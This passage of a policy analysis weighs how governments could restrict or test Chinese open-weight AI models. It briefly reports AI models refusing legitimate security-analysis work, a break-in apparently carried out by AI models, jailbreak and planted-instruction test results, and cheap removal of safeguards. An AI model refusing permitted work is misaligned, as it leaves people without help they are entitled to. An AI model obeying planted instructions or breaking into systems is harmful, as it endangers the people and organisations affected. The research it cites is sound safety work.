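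The report makes 12 recommendations, including that Washington bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the bar would also cover federal systems, with a narrow waiver process. The chairmen also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

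Others had already objected to broad restrictions. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 American startups asked for targeted safeguards instead of a ban, which they said would leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published argues that open weights keep customers from being locked into one supplier, which is almost the opposite of what the chairmen fear. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, 2026), published by a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest, quotes experts who call the inquiry politically driven.

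The comparison with Huawei overstates how dependent these companies are. A phone network needs spare parts and updates from its supplier, but a company can keep running a downloaded model whatever the developer does later. DoorDash said it would need up to six months to replace one model inside a larger system, but could switch away from most others almost immediately. The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

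AI models are harder to detect than Huawei equipment. Inspectors can find a radio on a phone mast, but a company can adapt a model, rename it and sell it inside another product, as Anysphere did. A country enforcing a safety standard would have the same difficulty with models from any country, not just China.

### What governments have restricted so far

Most restrictions have concerned DeepSeek, whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. They cover different people and leave different things available:

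| Measure | Who has to act | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection order, January 2025 | DeepSeek | The downloadable model, and other companies' services built on it |
| South Korea's suspension of the app, February–April 2025 | DeepSeek | The website, apps already on people's phones, the downloadable model |
| Australia's ban on government devices, February 2025 | Federal agencies | All private use |
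| Taiwan's public-sector ban, early 2025 | Agencies, public schools, state-owned companies | Private use |
| Czech public-sector ban, July 2025 | Public bodies | Private use, and open models run locally without contacting DeepSeek |
| US defence law, December 2025 | The Defense Department, and contractors when they work for it | Contractors' other business |

Italy's order, described earlier, protected Italians' personal data only from DeepSeek's own service. If a hospital in Milan had run DeepSeek's model on its own server, no data would have gone to DeepSeek and the order wouldn't have applied. The hospital would still have had to obey privacy law.

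South Korea got a clearer result. Its privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without proper consent. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of the app, changed its privacy terms, and returned to the app stores after about ten weeks. The market-access condition worked because DeepSeek wanted Korean users for a service it ran itself.

The Czech rule distinguishes DeepSeek's service from its open models, which public bodies may use if experts can examine the code and the models run locally. That makes sense for a rule against spying, but an AI safety standard would also have to cover local copies, because a model that can help with a cyberattack is just as dangerous without a connection to China.

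American rules have also concentrated on public bodies. SecurityWeek reports that some federal agencies and several states banned DeepSeek from government devices. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill from June 2025, would bar federal agencies from buying or using models from companies tied to China or other foreign adversaries. MeriTalk says exceptions would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office. None of these measures would have required Airbnb to stop using Qwen for customer support.

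### Why a drone is easier to stop

The United States has a stronger rule for drones. Most devices that emit radio signals need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import, advertise or sell them in the country. In December 2025 the FCC put all foreign-made drones and their main parts on a list of products that can't get new approvals. JETRO's *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026) describes this as, in effect, a ban on new foreign models.

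Companies can't legally sell a drone without FCC approval, so the FCC didn't have to find each one. It could also make exceptions, as it did in January 2026 when it temporarily exempted drones on a Defense Department list and products with enough American content.

Even this rule lets people keep flying the drones they own and lets shops keep selling designs that the FCC approved earlier. In October 2025 the FCC created a procedure for stopping further sales of approved products, but it has not used it against these drones. The rule will cover more of the market each year as old drones break. An AI model doesn't wear out, although its users may replace it with a better one.

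Nobody needs the FCC's approval to publish a model. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), so a foreign government would have had 11 days to react before anyone could download them. Congress could require approval before publication. However, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an outright ban could conflict with constitutional free speech rights, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

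### Where a rule could still apply

A business that uses a downloaded model still depends on other companies, and governments can regulate those.

| Point of control | Possible rule | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model repositories | Remove or label models that fail a safety test | Copies under new names, foreign repositories, direct file sharing |
| Cloud hosts | Don't offer untested models | Customers who load the file themselves, and companies with their own servers |
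| Commercial deployers | Use only models that meet the standard | Criminals, private individuals and suppliers who hide a model's origin |
| Insurers | Require evidence of testing before covering a business | Uninsured users, and policies that exclude AI altogether |
| Public buyers | Require suppliers to list and test their models | Everyone who sells nothing to the government |

Import rules would be hard to enforce through repositories such as Hugging Face, even though many developers use them. Just Security reports that developers have made more than 200,000 models from Qwen alone. If checking each one took an hour, the work would take about 100 people a full year. Users also upload copies of models under new names. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined models that developers had modified to remove safeguards and found that 57 percent were based on Western models and 38 percent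 on Chinese ones, so a rule against Chinese models would miss most of them.

A cloud company knows which models it offers as a ready-made service, and could easily withdraw one. If a customer rents a bare server and loads its own files, the company would have to inspect those files to learn which model the customer is running. Most customers would object to that, and some would move to a host in another country.

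Commercial deployers are a better target because they have something to lose. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points to the EU's revised law on defective products, which can make a company liable for harm from a model it has modified. Member states must apply the law from 9 December 2026. A company that might have to pay damages has a reason to ask its suppliers which model they use. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* says companies are already starting to check a model's origin before they buy.

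Liability would also give insurers a reason to ask about testing. But several American insurers asked regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude losses from AI, and an insurer that doesn't cover those losses has no reason to care which model its customer runs.

Public buyers can set conditions on the models their suppliers use without banning anything, and suppliers may find it simpler to use the same models for all customers. The wording of these conditions matters because a supplier may not know which models it is using. For example, if a contractor's programmers use Cursor to write software for a federal agency, they may unknowingly be using a model built on one of Moonshot's. The contractor can't report this unless Anysphere, which makes Cursor, discloses it.

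No rule for businesses would stop a determined criminal. The House Homeland Security Committee describes attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

### What safety tests have found

Regulators can test an open-weight model without its developer's help. The secondary rule sketched earlier depended on a local affiliate that might not have the model, but with open weights, regulators can download it themselves. They can do so only after the developer publishes the weights, so testing can't prevent the release. They could still use the results to decide which models hospitals and banks may use.

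The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

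Earlier that year the technology company Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on the original R1, and the model blocked none. Weak safeguards were not unique to China, since Meta's Llama 3.1 failed on 96 percent of the prompts. OpenAI's o1-preview failed on 26 percent.

Dangerous abilities matter more as the models improve. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far.

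According to the committees' figures in Bot Mutiny, Zhipu's original model refused about 95 percent of harmful requests, but only 3 to 6 percent after modifications that cost an estimated $4,400. A safety standard that tested only the published version could therefore pass a model whose safeguards almost any criminal group could afford to remove. Testers would need to remove the safeguards and then judge what the model can do.

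### China's own rules

China began regulating generative AI before the EU did. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China have had to follow rules on training data, content and users' privacy. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Several hundred services have registered.

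A national standard that took effect in November 2025 describes how to do the tests. It lists 31 risks, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and sets a minimum refusal rate of 95 percent for questions a model should refuse. Chinese regulators can keep a service from launching until they are satisfied, a power that American federal regulators have generally lacked.

Most of the 31 risks, though, concern political content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms. The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer could publish a model for foreigners without having to follow them. A voluntary, government-backed framework from September 2025 goes further, discussing the risks of AI helping people with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and of humans losing control over AI. In December 2024, 17 Chinese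 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments that cover testing before release.

China might therefore count as a holdout from a standard on dangerous abilities while having stricter rules than many members on other matters. Its companies already have testing teams and a regulator to report to, so recognition of equivalence would be easier to reach than if China were starting from nothing. Members would have to ask China to extend its tests to weapons and cyberattacks, and to models that a company publishes only abroad.

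### Could a ban reduce safety?

Gomes argues that restricting open models may move the risk instead of reducing it. People who still wanted the models would use them secretly or turn to providers in countries with weaker oversight, where regulators would know less about what they were doing. Poorer countries would also lose one of their few ways to run advanced AI on their own computers.

As evidence, Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner. Of these leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees in their organisations were using public AI tools that the employer had forbidden. These cases mostly involved employees using unapproved services, so the survey can't show how many companies would defy a law against a particular model. Large companies with lawyers and auditors would probably obey such a law. Gomes's argument is stronger for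 individuals and small firms, but it applies less where people have a good legal alternative.

Security researchers may also need a model that a cautious regulator might forbid. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models, it first tried two of Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* reports that Hugging Face then made progress with a compressed version of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which the American company Nvidia had published. A safety standard could allow for this by licensing security researchers to use models that ordinary businesses can't.

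Requiring safety tests is milder than a ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes banning open-weight models but wants mandatory safety tests for all models before release, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if open ones faced higher costs. The proposal does not cover what a government should do when a foreign developer publishes an untested model.

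### Offering a substitute

Governments could instead help companies offer models that meet the standard and are as cheap and adaptable as the Chinese ones. The House chairmen recommend a national effort to build American open-weight models. Bot Mutiny reports that the highest-ranked American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese models.

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026 and presented it as an American alternative. Companies that chose Chinese models mainly for their price might switch if Ergo is cheap enough to run. Those that want the most capable open model would switch only if Ergo performs at least as well as the Chinese models.

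Americans already adopt some domestic models quickly. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with those of similarly sized models and found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the typical number. The download counts are worldwide, so they also suggest that foreign customers will use an American model when it suits them.

A substitute doesn't require anyone to trace files, and gives China little reason to retaliate. But it makes AI safer only if its developer has tested it properly. Users can strip its safeguards too. Replacing Qwen with an untested American model would satisfy the House chairmen's concern about China without improving safety. Criminals would keep choosing whichever model helps them most.

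China may itself make its best models harder to download. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that China's most powerful models won't remain freely downloadable. Chinese developers would then have to sell foreign customers access to those models as a service. A market-access condition would be much more effective because the developers would have foreign sales to lose, but the models they had already published would remain in use.
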